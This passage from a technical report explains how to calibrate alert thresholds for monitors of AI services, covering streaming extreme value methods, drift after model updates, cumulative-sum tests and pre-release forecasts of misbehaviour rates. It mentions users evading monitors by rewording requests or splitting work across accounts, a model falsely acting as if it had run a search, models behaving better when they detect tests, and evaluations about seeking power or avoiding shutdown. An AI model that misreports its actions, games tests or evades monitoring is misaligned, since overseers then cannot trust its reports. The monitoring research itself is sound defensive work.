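Siffer and colleagues turned peaks over threshold into SPOT (streaming peaks over threshold), an algorithm that updates the alert threshold as scores arrive. The operator chooses a target rate, q, which corresponds to α. SPOT takes about 1,000 initial scores, sets the cut-off at their 98th percentile, fits the generalized Pareto curve and calculates the first threshold.

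It then treats each new score in one of three ways:

- If the score is above the alert threshold, SPOT raises an alert and leaves the score out of the fit.
- If it lies between the cut-off and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the excesses, refits the curve and recalculates the threshold.
- If it is below the cut-off, SPOT only adds one to the count of scores seen.

Leaving out the scores that trigger alerts keeps obvious attacks from distorting the fit, but it also discards the highest harmless scores, which lowers the threshold. Harmful scores just below the threshold enter the fit and raise the threshold.

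The first threshold is estimated from only about 20 excesses. For the lognormal scores, its standard error is about 24 by the large-sample formula, more than half the correct value. Later scores reduce this error if they come from the same distribution.

Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on 15,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution, with q = 1 in 1,000. They repeated this 100 times for each of five initial sample sizes, from 300 to 5,000. The average error in the threshold fell as more values arrived and ended at about the same level for every initial size. They measured this error as a percentage of the correct threshold, but a small percentage error in the threshold can cause a much larger one in the number of false alarms. In this test, a threshold that is 5% too low produces about 66% more false alarms than planned.

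The security test used real internet traffic from the MAWI archive, which publishes 15 minutes of recordings a day. A high share of SYN packets, which open connections, can be a sign of a network scan. Siffer and colleagues calculated this share for every 50-millisecond window, set up SPOT on the last 1,000 windows from 17 August 2012, and ran it on the next day's recording with q = 1 in 10,000. They flagged every flow in any window where SPOT raised an alert. This caught 86% of the flows labelled as anomalous, with a false-positive rate below 4%.

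The 4% rate is compatible with the target of 1 in 10,000 because q applies to windows and the reported rates apply to flows. One flagged window can contain many harmless flows. This mismatch also means that the test doesn't show whether SPOT achieved its target. A 15-minute recording has about 18,000 windows, so even a perfect threshold would give only about two false alarms on average, too few to measure the rate. The labels came from other anomaly detectors, which adds uncertainty.

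### Does the method make no assumption on the distribution?

SPOT relies on assumptions about the tail and about how the scores arise, several of which Siffer and colleagues state in their paper. They write in the abstract that the method "makes no assumption on the distribution", which is fair in the narrow sense that the operator doesn't have to decide whether the scores are normal, lognormal or something else.

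The first condition is that a limit exists. In *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, Vignotto and Engelke (2020) require that the distribution of the largest of n scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, converge as n grows to a distribution that is not concentrated on a single value. Most continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition. The scores of a monitor that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 do not, because the tail ends in a few large steps that no cut-off can smooth out.

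The cut-off must also be high enough for the limiting curve to fit, and a sample may not show when it is too low. Suppose one harmless session in 2,000 on the example service comes from a security researcher and scores above 50, while the rest have the exponential tail from the earlier table. A sample of 1,000 sessions has a 61% chance of containing none of the researchers' sessions. The curve would then appear to fit well and put the threshold near 20, causing about 600 false alarms a day. No method can detect such sessions from a sample that doesn't include them, but a fitted curve makes it easy to overlook the possibility that they exist.

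How far into the tail the extreme value curve starts to fit well also depends on the units of the score. A probe's output can be written as a probability, as odds or as the logarithm of the odds, and all three rank the sessions identically. If the log-odds of harmless sessions have an exponential tail with a scale of 0.3, the shape parameter is 0 for the log-odds, 0.3 for the odds and −0.3 for the probabilities. The curve may fit a finite sample well in one of these units and badly in another. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) shows that raising the data to a power changes the shape seen in a finite sample and can change how fast the tail converges to the extreme value curve. *Improving extreme value statistics* gives the example of two analysts studying the largest disks in a set of boxes. One fits the radii and the other the areas, and this choice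 affects how well the curve fits.

The standard error formulas assume the scores are independent, as do Siffer and colleagues. But high scores often come in clusters, for example when one user repeats a similar request. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, correlation between successive values had little effect on the choice of cut-off, but it heavily biased estimates of extreme levels unless the analyst allowed for it. A traditional remedy is to keep only the highest value in each cluster, much as an operator can calibrate on the highest score in each task.

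Finally, the distribution must stay the same. SPOT assumes this for the scores themselves, while its variant DSPOT assumes it only for their distance from a moving average.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the fitted curve describes only harmless scores and gives no information about harmful ones. Vignotto and Engelke criticise an earlier detector, the extreme value machine, for blurring this distinction. It uses the distances between known classes to decide whether a new object belongs to one of them. If one known class is far from the others, the detector accepts almost anything near it, including objects of a new kind. It also came with no procedure for setting its threshold to a chosen false-alarm rate, so using extreme value theory does not in itself control false alarms.

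### When counting is better

Ahn and colleagues compared how many observations different methods need to estimate a tail probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Counting needs about 480/p observations. The other figures below come from using the same accuracy target in their formulas, which give sample sizes that are sufficient but usually larger than necessary.

| Assumption about the distribution | Observations for p = 1 in 10,000 | Observations for p = 1 in a million |
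|---|---|---|
| None (counting) | 4.8 million | 480 million |
| Standard normal form, mean and variance unknown | 84,000 | 187,000 |
| Exponential, or Pareto with a known starting point | 68,000 | 154,000 |
| Generalized Pareto | more than counting in their experiment | about as many as counting, or more |

The amount of data required for the exponential and Pareto distributions grows with the square of log(1/p), as it does for the normal. Ahn and colleagues were surprised that the Pareto, with its heavy tail, requires no more data than the exponential. In both cases a single parameter determines how quickly the tail falls, and every observation helps to estimate it.

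For the generalized Pareto distribution, their bound grows as log(1/p) to the power 2 + 1/ξ, which is the fourth power when ξ = 0.5 and the seventh when ξ = 0.2. Even when the simulated data followed the distribution exactly, with ξ = 0.5, counting needed fewer observations than fitting for probabilities of about 1 in a million or larger. In a second experiment, the data only approached a generalized Pareto tail. With more than a billion observations, the fit still did not come within 10% of a probability of about 1 in a million at any cut-off they tried, while counting would have needed about half as many observations to do so. They concluded that counting may be preferable for probabilities as low as 1 in a million.

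Defenders of extreme value theory can reply that the first result depends on the estimators. Ahn and colleagues used a version of the Hill estimator for the shape and derived the scale from the average excess. Their theorem requires ξ below 0.5, because the variance is infinite at 0.5 and above, but their experiment used exactly 0.5. The usual large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives very different numbers. If all the data followed their generalized Pareto distribution, about 150,000 observations would be enough for 1 in 10,000, and about 430,000 for 1 in a million.

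At best, a monitor's scores would follow the curve only in the tail. If the top 1% of scores followed it with the same shape, maximum likelihood would require about 2 million sessions for a rate of 1 in 10,000, less than half as many as counting, and about 15 million for a rate of 1 in a million, roughly a thirtieth as many.

Researchers have proposed other ways to choose the cut-off. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves (2019), in *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis*, use statistics that are less affected by single extreme values, and report good performance on small samples. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) automates the choice with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and corrects for bias.

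The problem in the second experiment is harder to fix. When the tail only approaches the limiting curve, a better estimator reduces the random error but not the error from using the wrong curve. With enough data, counting will then be more accurate, as it would be for the lognormal scores at 1 in a million.

Another reply is that people use extreme value theory when they have too little data to estimate the rate by counting. Belzile and Davison's simulations estimated the 1-in-1,000 score from 2,000 observations, of which only about two would lie above it. An operator with so little data can't collect 480,000 observations to meet Ahn and colleagues' standard, and may not need accuracy to within 10%. If the plan is for 100 false alarms a day and the staff can cope with anything from 50 to 200, a rough extrapolation could be good enough. For the lognormal scores, though, even 10,000 sessions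 would not reliably bring the false-alarm rate within a factor of two of the target.

A large AI service usually has enough scores to set a threshold by counting. The example service collects 4.8 million scores in five days, and nobody has to read the sessions to rank them. A single day's scores include about 100 above the 1-in-10,000 level, which is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 20%. Fitting a curve to the tail would add little, and the curve might be wrong.

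A fitted tail can provide a provisional threshold for a product in its first hours, for a customer who needs a separate threshold, for a monitor so expensive that it scores only a small sample, or for a target of 1 in a million or lower. The operator replaces it once there are enough scores to set one by counting. But the calibration sample can't be very small. Even the largest sample in Gao's audit would leave only 19 excesses above its 95th percentile, which is just short of the suggested minimum, and the fit would still have to extrapolate a long way to reach 1 in 10,000.

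## When normal behaviour changes

The example service can set an accurate threshold by counting a few days of scores, but the threshold becomes wrong if harmless sessions start to score differently, which is one form of drift. New customers bring new kinds of work, and a new coding tool may fill transcripts with system commands that raise the monitor's scores. A new version of the model may write differently or have different internal activations, and a retrained monitor can give the same session a different score. Even without such a change, the calibration sample may not match what follows, as seems to have happened in Gao's AgentDojo test.

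In the version of the service with an exponential tail, a threshold of 20 gives 100 false alarms a day. If an update adds 5 to every score, harmless and harmful alike, false alarms rise to 1,000 a day and the correct threshold becomes 25. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed. If the update subtracts 5 instead, false alarms fall to 10 a day, and a harmful session that would have scored 22 now scores 17 and raises no alert. Staff are much more likely to complain about the first change than the second.

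The harmful behaviour can drift too. People learn to avoid wording that sets off the monitor, or a more capable model misbehaves in ways the monitor's designers never saw. Detection then falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same. Adjusting the threshold to recent harmless scores can correct for drift in normal behaviour, but the operator needs current examples of the harmful behaviour, real or staged, to reveal drift in that behaviour.

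### Monitors after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how the false-alarm rate changes when a company updates a model but leaves its monitor unchanged. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with its successor. Across 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in seven.

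False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between two releases of the instruction-tuned model, the false-alarm rate instead fell to about a twentieth of its former value, and detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed there either, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a team that checked only the AUROC would have missed both failures.

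Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Another nine tests were closer to the updates made by companies that already run an instruction-tuned model, and in these, six thresholds stayed within a factor of two. The two groups also differed in how the model read the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. The purpose of an update may also matter. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on one set of safety data, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer rose to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after fine-tuning on general instructions.

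Updates can also damage the ranking itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases in any quantization family, compared with 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with small added sets of weights. For probes that detect harmful prompts, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points across all updates. Moving the threshold can't recover this loss, because the measure already allows the threshold to move. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test sets had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on one or two of them.

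Duan repaired the ranking without new labels by mapping the updated model's activations to the old model's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But in Shire and Kim's tests, one such mapping left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 every time, so the operator still has to reset the threshold.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which toxicity classifiers fell to near-random performance when the vector representing a text was shifted by 2% of the vector's length. The classifiers' stated confidence stayed high. These shifts were simulated, so the result doesn't show how often real updates break a classifier.

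### Recalibrating on stored or recent sessions

After an update, the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and recalculate the threshold from their scores. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This method applies less directly to long conversations, because the user's later messages would have depended on the new model's replies.

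*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) proposes converting a monitor's raw scores into false-alarm rates, measured on harmless examples, for each retrained release. A threshold on the converted scale then represents the same false-alarm rate on harmless examples in every release, so the software that acts on it doesn't need to change.

Changes in users do not happen on a known date. An operator can handle them by keeping a moving window of the last W scores and setting the threshold at the score that a fraction α of them exceed. Each new score replaces the oldest one.

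A short window reacts quickly but gives a noisy threshold. One hour of the example service contains about 42,000 sessions, and only about four of them exceed the 1-in-10,000 score, so the false-alarm rate would typically be off by about half. A one-day window reduces that error to about 10% and covers the daily cycle of use. If every score rises by 5, the service with a one-day window gets about 256 false alarms on the first day and 100 a day after that. A fixed threshold would give 1,000 on the first day. A seven-day window gives about 640 on the first day and 1,800 over the first week.

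### Scoring departures from a local average

Siffer and colleagues adapted SPOT, their streaming method for fitting the tail, to data whose level changes. Their variant, DSPOT, averages the last d scores that raised no alert. It subtracts this average from each new score and applies SPOT to the difference:

difference = score − average of the last d normal scores

The alert threshold for the original score is the current average plus SPOT's threshold for the differences, so it moves with the average.

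This adjustment handles a slow rise in all scores but not a change in their spread. Suppose the scores of harmless sessions on the example service all become 25% larger. The correct threshold rises from 20 to 25, but the average rises only from about 2.2 to 2.7. With this adjustment alone, the service would get about 520 false alarms a day, compared with 630 with no adjustment. The fitted tail also adapts, but slowly, because it still includes the old extremes.

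Siffer and colleagues found the reverse problem in satellite measurements of a magnetic field, where early peaks above the local average kept the upper limit high long after such peaks had stopped. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. If a very large jump puts every new score above the threshold, none of them enters the average, and the alerts never stop.

### Moving the threshold after every session

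Quantile tracking needs no fitted curve and no window. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, update a threshold q with the rule

new q = q + η × (e − α)

where e is 1 if the latest score exceeded q and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. An alert raises the threshold by almost η, and a session without an alert lowers it by ηα. The two movements balance when a share α of sessions raise alerts.

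If the scores have a fixed range, the long-run share of sessions that trigger alerts approaches α, even if an adversary chooses the scores. Suppose scores on the example service run from 0 to 100. A step of 10 guarantees between 89 and 111 alerts every day, while a step of 1 allows anywhere from 0 to 201. But the larger step makes the threshold erratic. If an alert occurs when the threshold is 20, the threshold rises to 30 and takes 10,000 sessions without an alert to come back down. The service would miss a harmful session that scored 25 soon after the alert.

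Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target rate instead:

new αₜ = αₜ + γ × (α − e)

The threshold is set so that a share αₜ of past scores exceed it. Each alert lowers αₜ, which raises the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this method is a special case of quantile tracking. Both papers are about forecasting, where an error is an outcome outside the predicted range, so the forecaster has to see each outcome to identify errors. A monitor's operator can see immediately whether a score exceeded the threshold, but has to review the alert to know whether it was false.

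Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005 with an error target of 10%. In predictions of stock-market volatility, their adaptive method stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The same step size would be useless for the example service, where α is 1 in 10,000. A single alert would push αₜ below zero, making the threshold infinite, and the monitor could not raise another alert for about 9,800 sessions. It would be off for most of the day and still have the guaranteed long-run alert rate. A step size of 0.00001 avoids this, but the alert rate is then guaranteed to be within α of its target only after a billion sessions, or 1,000 days. A good starting threshold would shorten that considerably.

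Later methods depend less on the choice of step. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a method that adapts to shifts of unknown size, and *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes one that combines several controllers with different settings.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. If an operator recalculates it after every session, the chance that at least one of the intervals excludes the true value eventually rises well above the stated error rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the operator watches.

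Sun and colleagues use one to track the quantile that serves as the threshold. A score above the upper end of the current interval raises an alert, a score below the lower end passes, and the method abstains on scores in between. To detect a change, the method compares intervals built from earlier scores with intervals built from later ones, and restarts if they don't overlap.

The method needs no feedback about which sessions were harmful, but the operator must choose the share of scores to treat as anomalies. Sun and colleagues count a mistake when a score falls on the wrong side of the true quantile, so a harmful session with an ordinary score would not count as a mistake. If scores are independent and their distribution stays the same, then with high probability the method makes no mistakes, and the number of abstentions grows roughly with the square root of the number of sessions. When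 the distribution changes, the number of mistakes depends on the number and size of the changes, but not on the number of sessions. Sun and colleagues also prove that no method can match this accuracy without abstaining.

For a million sessions, the formula allows the method to abstain on more than 19,000, and somebody has to decide what happens to those. The proofs also assume that changes are abrupt and far apart. Sun and colleagues say their method does not cover gradual drift or scores that depend on one another.

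In simulations with sudden changes and 2,000 normally distributed scores per stream, the method made about 5 mistakes per stream and abstained on 33% of scores. DSPOT made 225 mistakes per stream, and a form of quantile tracking made 219. In a test on images of handwritten digits that changed partway through, the method made about 9 mistakes per 1,000 images when a neural network supplied the scores, but 76 when a different detector supplied them.

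The largest test used about 196 million anomaly scores from two cloud-computing services, with a target of one alert per million. The method abstained on 10% to 14% of scores and flagged 0.005% to 0.008%, or 50 to 80 times the target. DSPOT flagged 2.9% and 3.9%. The main text gives the target as 0.001%, ten times the experiment's setting, but the method's alert rate exceeds that too. The average stream had only about 11,000 scores, far too few to locate a one-in-a-million score by counting. The study did not report whether the flagged scores were real problems, so its results are evidence only about the number of alerts.

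### Adding up many small signals

Someone can also split a harmful project into sessions that each look almost ordinary. Suppose every session from one account scores 8. About 2.5% of harmless sessions score higher, so lowering the alert threshold to 8 would produce 25,000 false alarms a day.

A cumulative-sum test, known as CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For each account, the operator keeps a running total

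new total = max(0, old total + score − k)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lies between the average harmless score and the average score to be detected, so the total tends to return to zero for harmless accounts and to climb for harmful ones. With k = 5 and h = 24, the account scoring 8 gains 3 per session and sets off the alarm at the ninth. If harmless sessions are independent, the whole service gets at most about 10 false alarms a day from this test.

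They are not independent for a student who spends weeks taking apart old malware, and that student would set off the alarm just as quickly. The test also misses people who spread the work over many accounts. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of up to 10,000 software agents, each of which sends only three requests. It scores the whole stream of requests together and records the highest score in each of 299 harmless streams. To target false alarms on 1% of streams, it sets the threshold at the third highest of these 299 scores. The resulting false alarm rate is 1% on average, but there is a 42% chance that it is higher.

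### The objection to a constant number of alerts

Moving windows and quantile tracking keep alerts at a constant share of all sessions, including harmful ones. If harmful sessions become more common, these rules raise the threshold, which limits the reviewers' workload.

Suppose harmful sessions on the example service have scores spread evenly between 10 and 50, and their number grows from 1 to 500 a day.

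| | 1 harmful session a day | 500 a day, threshold fixed at 20 | 500 a day, alerts held at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 20 | 20 | 42 |
| Alerts a day | 101 | 475 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions caught | 0.75 | 375 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 0.25 | 125 | 400 |
| Precision | 0.7% | 79% | almost 100% |

The number of alerts stays the same while the detection rate drops from 75% to 20%. Careful reviewers would notice that nearly every alert was now real. But the change would go unnoticed if an automatic safeguard handled the alerts or managers saw only the daily total.

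Shire and Kim measured this effect with a rule that adjusts the threshold after an update so that the same share of live traffic stays above it. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, the rule caught only 20% to 23% of them in one collection of prompts and 31% to 32% in another. Thresholds reset on stored harmless prompts caught at least 35% in the first collection and 62% in the second. When harmful prompts reached 25% of traffic, the live-traffic rule caught less than 7% in both.

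A fixed reference sample avoids the problem because new harmful sessions never enter it. The operator rescores the sample after each update and sets the threshold from it alone. But the sample gradually stops resembling current use, and any additions need careful screening. In Shire and Kim's tests, ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 reference prompts reduced detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%. A 1% target allows only ten of the 1,000 reference prompts to score above the threshold, and the harmful prompts took up all ten places.

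The operator can also count the sessions that exceed a fixed score each day and set a separate alarm on that count. A jump in the count from 101 to 475 would be obvious. A rise from 1 to 21 harmful sessions would add only about 15 to a count that normally varies by about 10, but a cumulative-sum test could detect it. With an allowance of 107.5 a day and a limit of 40, the test would detect the rise in about a week on average and give a false alarm roughly once in four years, provided the daily counts are independent. Real counts often cluster, so the operator should set the limit from past data.

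The operator can't tell from the count whether harmful sessions have become more common or harmless ones have started to score higher. This is a reason to require human approval to raise the threshold but let it fall automatically. Before approving a rise, staff could read 100 randomly chosen sessions that scored above the old threshold. If an update had added 5 to every score, almost all of them would be harmless and raising the threshold would be justified. If harmful sessions had grown to 500 a day, about 79 of the 100 would be harmful.

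A team that can review 100 alerts can't review 475, which is a fair argument for keeping its workload constant. It makes sense to read the 100 highest-scoring alerts, all of which would be real in this example. But the service can do that without raising the alert threshold, and record the other 375 as unreviewed.

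## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs when it has hardly been seen

The methods described so far use the scores of harmless sessions to control false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends partly on the base rate π, the share of sessions that are harmful. For a rare behaviour, the operator may have to estimate π from few or no cases.

### When no cases have appeared

Suppose reviewers read n independent sessions, would recognise any harmful one, and find none. If the base rate is π, the chance of this result is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

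(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour never occurs in n sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. Claude Opus 5 made no misleading report in 472 test runs, so the upper bound on its rate of misleading reports on those tasks is about 0.6%. A single case in n sessions would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

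If the review recognises only a share d of harmful sessions, each session produces a confirmed case with probability πd. The rule then limits πd to 3/n, so the bound on the base rate becomes

π ≤ 3/(nd)

| Sessions examined, no cases found | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful sessions a day on the example service, at most | The same if the review recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
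| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 2 |

Staff who read 100 random sessions a day would need 82 years to reach the last row. A monitor that scores every session would take three days, but d is then the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of real alerts that reviewers recognise. If the monitor catches 60% and reviewers recognise 83%, d is about 50%. A company that reports no top-severity alerts can therefore put an upper bound only on the rate of behaviour that its monitor and reviewers can catch.

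The operator also has to estimate d, usually from staged examples. If the monitor catches all of 20 staged sessions, the same reasoning gives a detection rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to real misbehaviour only if it looks like the staged kind. If the monitor can't detect the real behaviour at all, d is zero and three days without a confirmed alert give no bound on how often it occurs.

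Independence matters here as it does for calibration samples. If 3 million sessions come from 30,000 people, and the behaviour appears either in all of a person's sessions or in none, the effective n is 30,000 and the bound is 1 in 10,000. The bound also applies only to the model that produced the sessions, so a company about to release a new model starts again with n = 0.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

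OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to increase the sample size n before release. Engineers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release. Both the conversation and the reply vary at random, as they do in real use.

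In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on four GPT-5-series models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were real GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts, rather than replays.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper evaluates these later forecasts. Nobody could have fitted them to the results, but they weren't all available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

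Across all the forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
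| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

All rates are per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled.

The results did not support the first registered hypothesis, that simulation would beat a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Nine of the rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between the two models, which favours the simpler forecast. Simulation was closer for eight of the 11 that changed more. An operator who already has a good rate for the old model gains most from simulation when the new model behaves differently.

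Williams and colleagues traced the errors by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The simulated rates should then match the real ones, so any gap comes from the simulation rather than from a change in what users ask. This gap explained most of the largest errors, and without it the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, even though they can't know what users will ask next year.

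Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test could behave better than usual. When classifying transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations.

The number of replays limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rarest of the 20 behaviours occurred 2.2 times per 100,000 replies, or once in about 45,000, so that test gives no evidence about accuracy near the limit. If each session on the example service has ten messages, a behaviour at the limit would occur about 50 times a day.

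New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than a known kind for an audit to find them reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 real conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could be 95% confident of noticing all of them only if each occurred at a rate of at least 1 in 35,000, which means about 20 expected cases in the sample. The rule of three would give 1 in 230,000 for the same sample, because it covers one behaviour that reviewers know how to recognise and would notice from a single case.

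The main study's simulation excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also replayed only one reply at a time. An agent that works for hours with software tools is harder to replay, because its tools depend on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate study, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools for 120,000 internal coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session and code, another model could hardly distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Replaying old conversations still wouldn't show misbehaviour that depends on a tool or type of request that didn't exist at the time.

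### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply nine times and a harmful one the tenth. Anthropic's forecasting paper uses each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if every reply seen so far was harmless. A count of bad replies can't distinguish such a query from one that would never cause the behaviour.

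The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities among many queries. The researchers convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

This keeps the order of the queries but spreads out the very small probabilities. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37. If the upper tail of these scores is exponential, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

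log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line. In extreme value theory, this fixes the tail's shape parameter at zero.

Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 queries gives a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies the exponent of the probability by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 should have one of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

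The overall rate of the behaviour is the average of p over all queries. On this line, that rate is about 1.3 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. The evaluation would contain only about one such query, so averaging p over its 1,000 queries would usually give too low a rate.

### A direct test of the normal tail

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the behaviour was producing a particular harmful sentence, whose probability researchers can calculate without generating any replies. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

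They compared the straight line with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which assumes that −log p is lognormal. Both methods used the same data and scale, so the comparison tests whether a normal curve fitted to ordinary queries can predict the worst one. The baseline underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model seem safer than it is.

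The difference was larger for another forecast, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. With 100 evaluation queries, the normal baseline was wrong by an average of 3.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,000. With 1,000 queries, its error grew to 4.0 orders of magnitude, because the extra data made the fit to ordinary queries more precise without making it more suitable for the tail. The straight line's error fell slightly with the same increase in queries, from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude.

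The straight line's forecasts of the worst query were still rough, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. Anthropic also reports that 72% of these forecasts were within one order of magnitude (unrelated to the 72% above). If both results cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query in the evaluation can change its slope a lot.

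The advantage also varied with the behaviour. In a second set of tests, the researchers gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For single questions, the straight-line method had about half the baseline's error. For averages and other summaries over random groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

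All of these forecasts assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers generated one pool of queries and divided it at random. Real users may ask for things that the evaluation never included, and people trying to misuse a model change their wording when it refuses. In either case, the line is fitted to the wrong population, and adding more queries from the evaluation distribution won't correct it.

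The method also works only if the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. The largest extrapolation in the tests was about three orders of magnitude. Anthropic thinks the line could extend to deployments with billions of queries, but hasn't tested this. Anthropic also suggests using the method to monitor live use, by tracking the highest elicitation probability and forecasting how long the deployment can continue at low risk. Using live queries would reduce the mismatch between evaluation and deployment, but the forecast would still fail if users later changed their behaviour.

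### Harmful replies to a fixed prompt

For most behaviours, no single sentence represents every harmful reply, so estimating the probability that a query elicits the behaviour requires sampling many replies. This is slow if only one in 10,000 is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered model that misbehaves more often.

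They collect the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how much less likely it was under the original model:

estimated probability = average of [h × (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)]

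where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and their probability ratio averages 1 in 2,000. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

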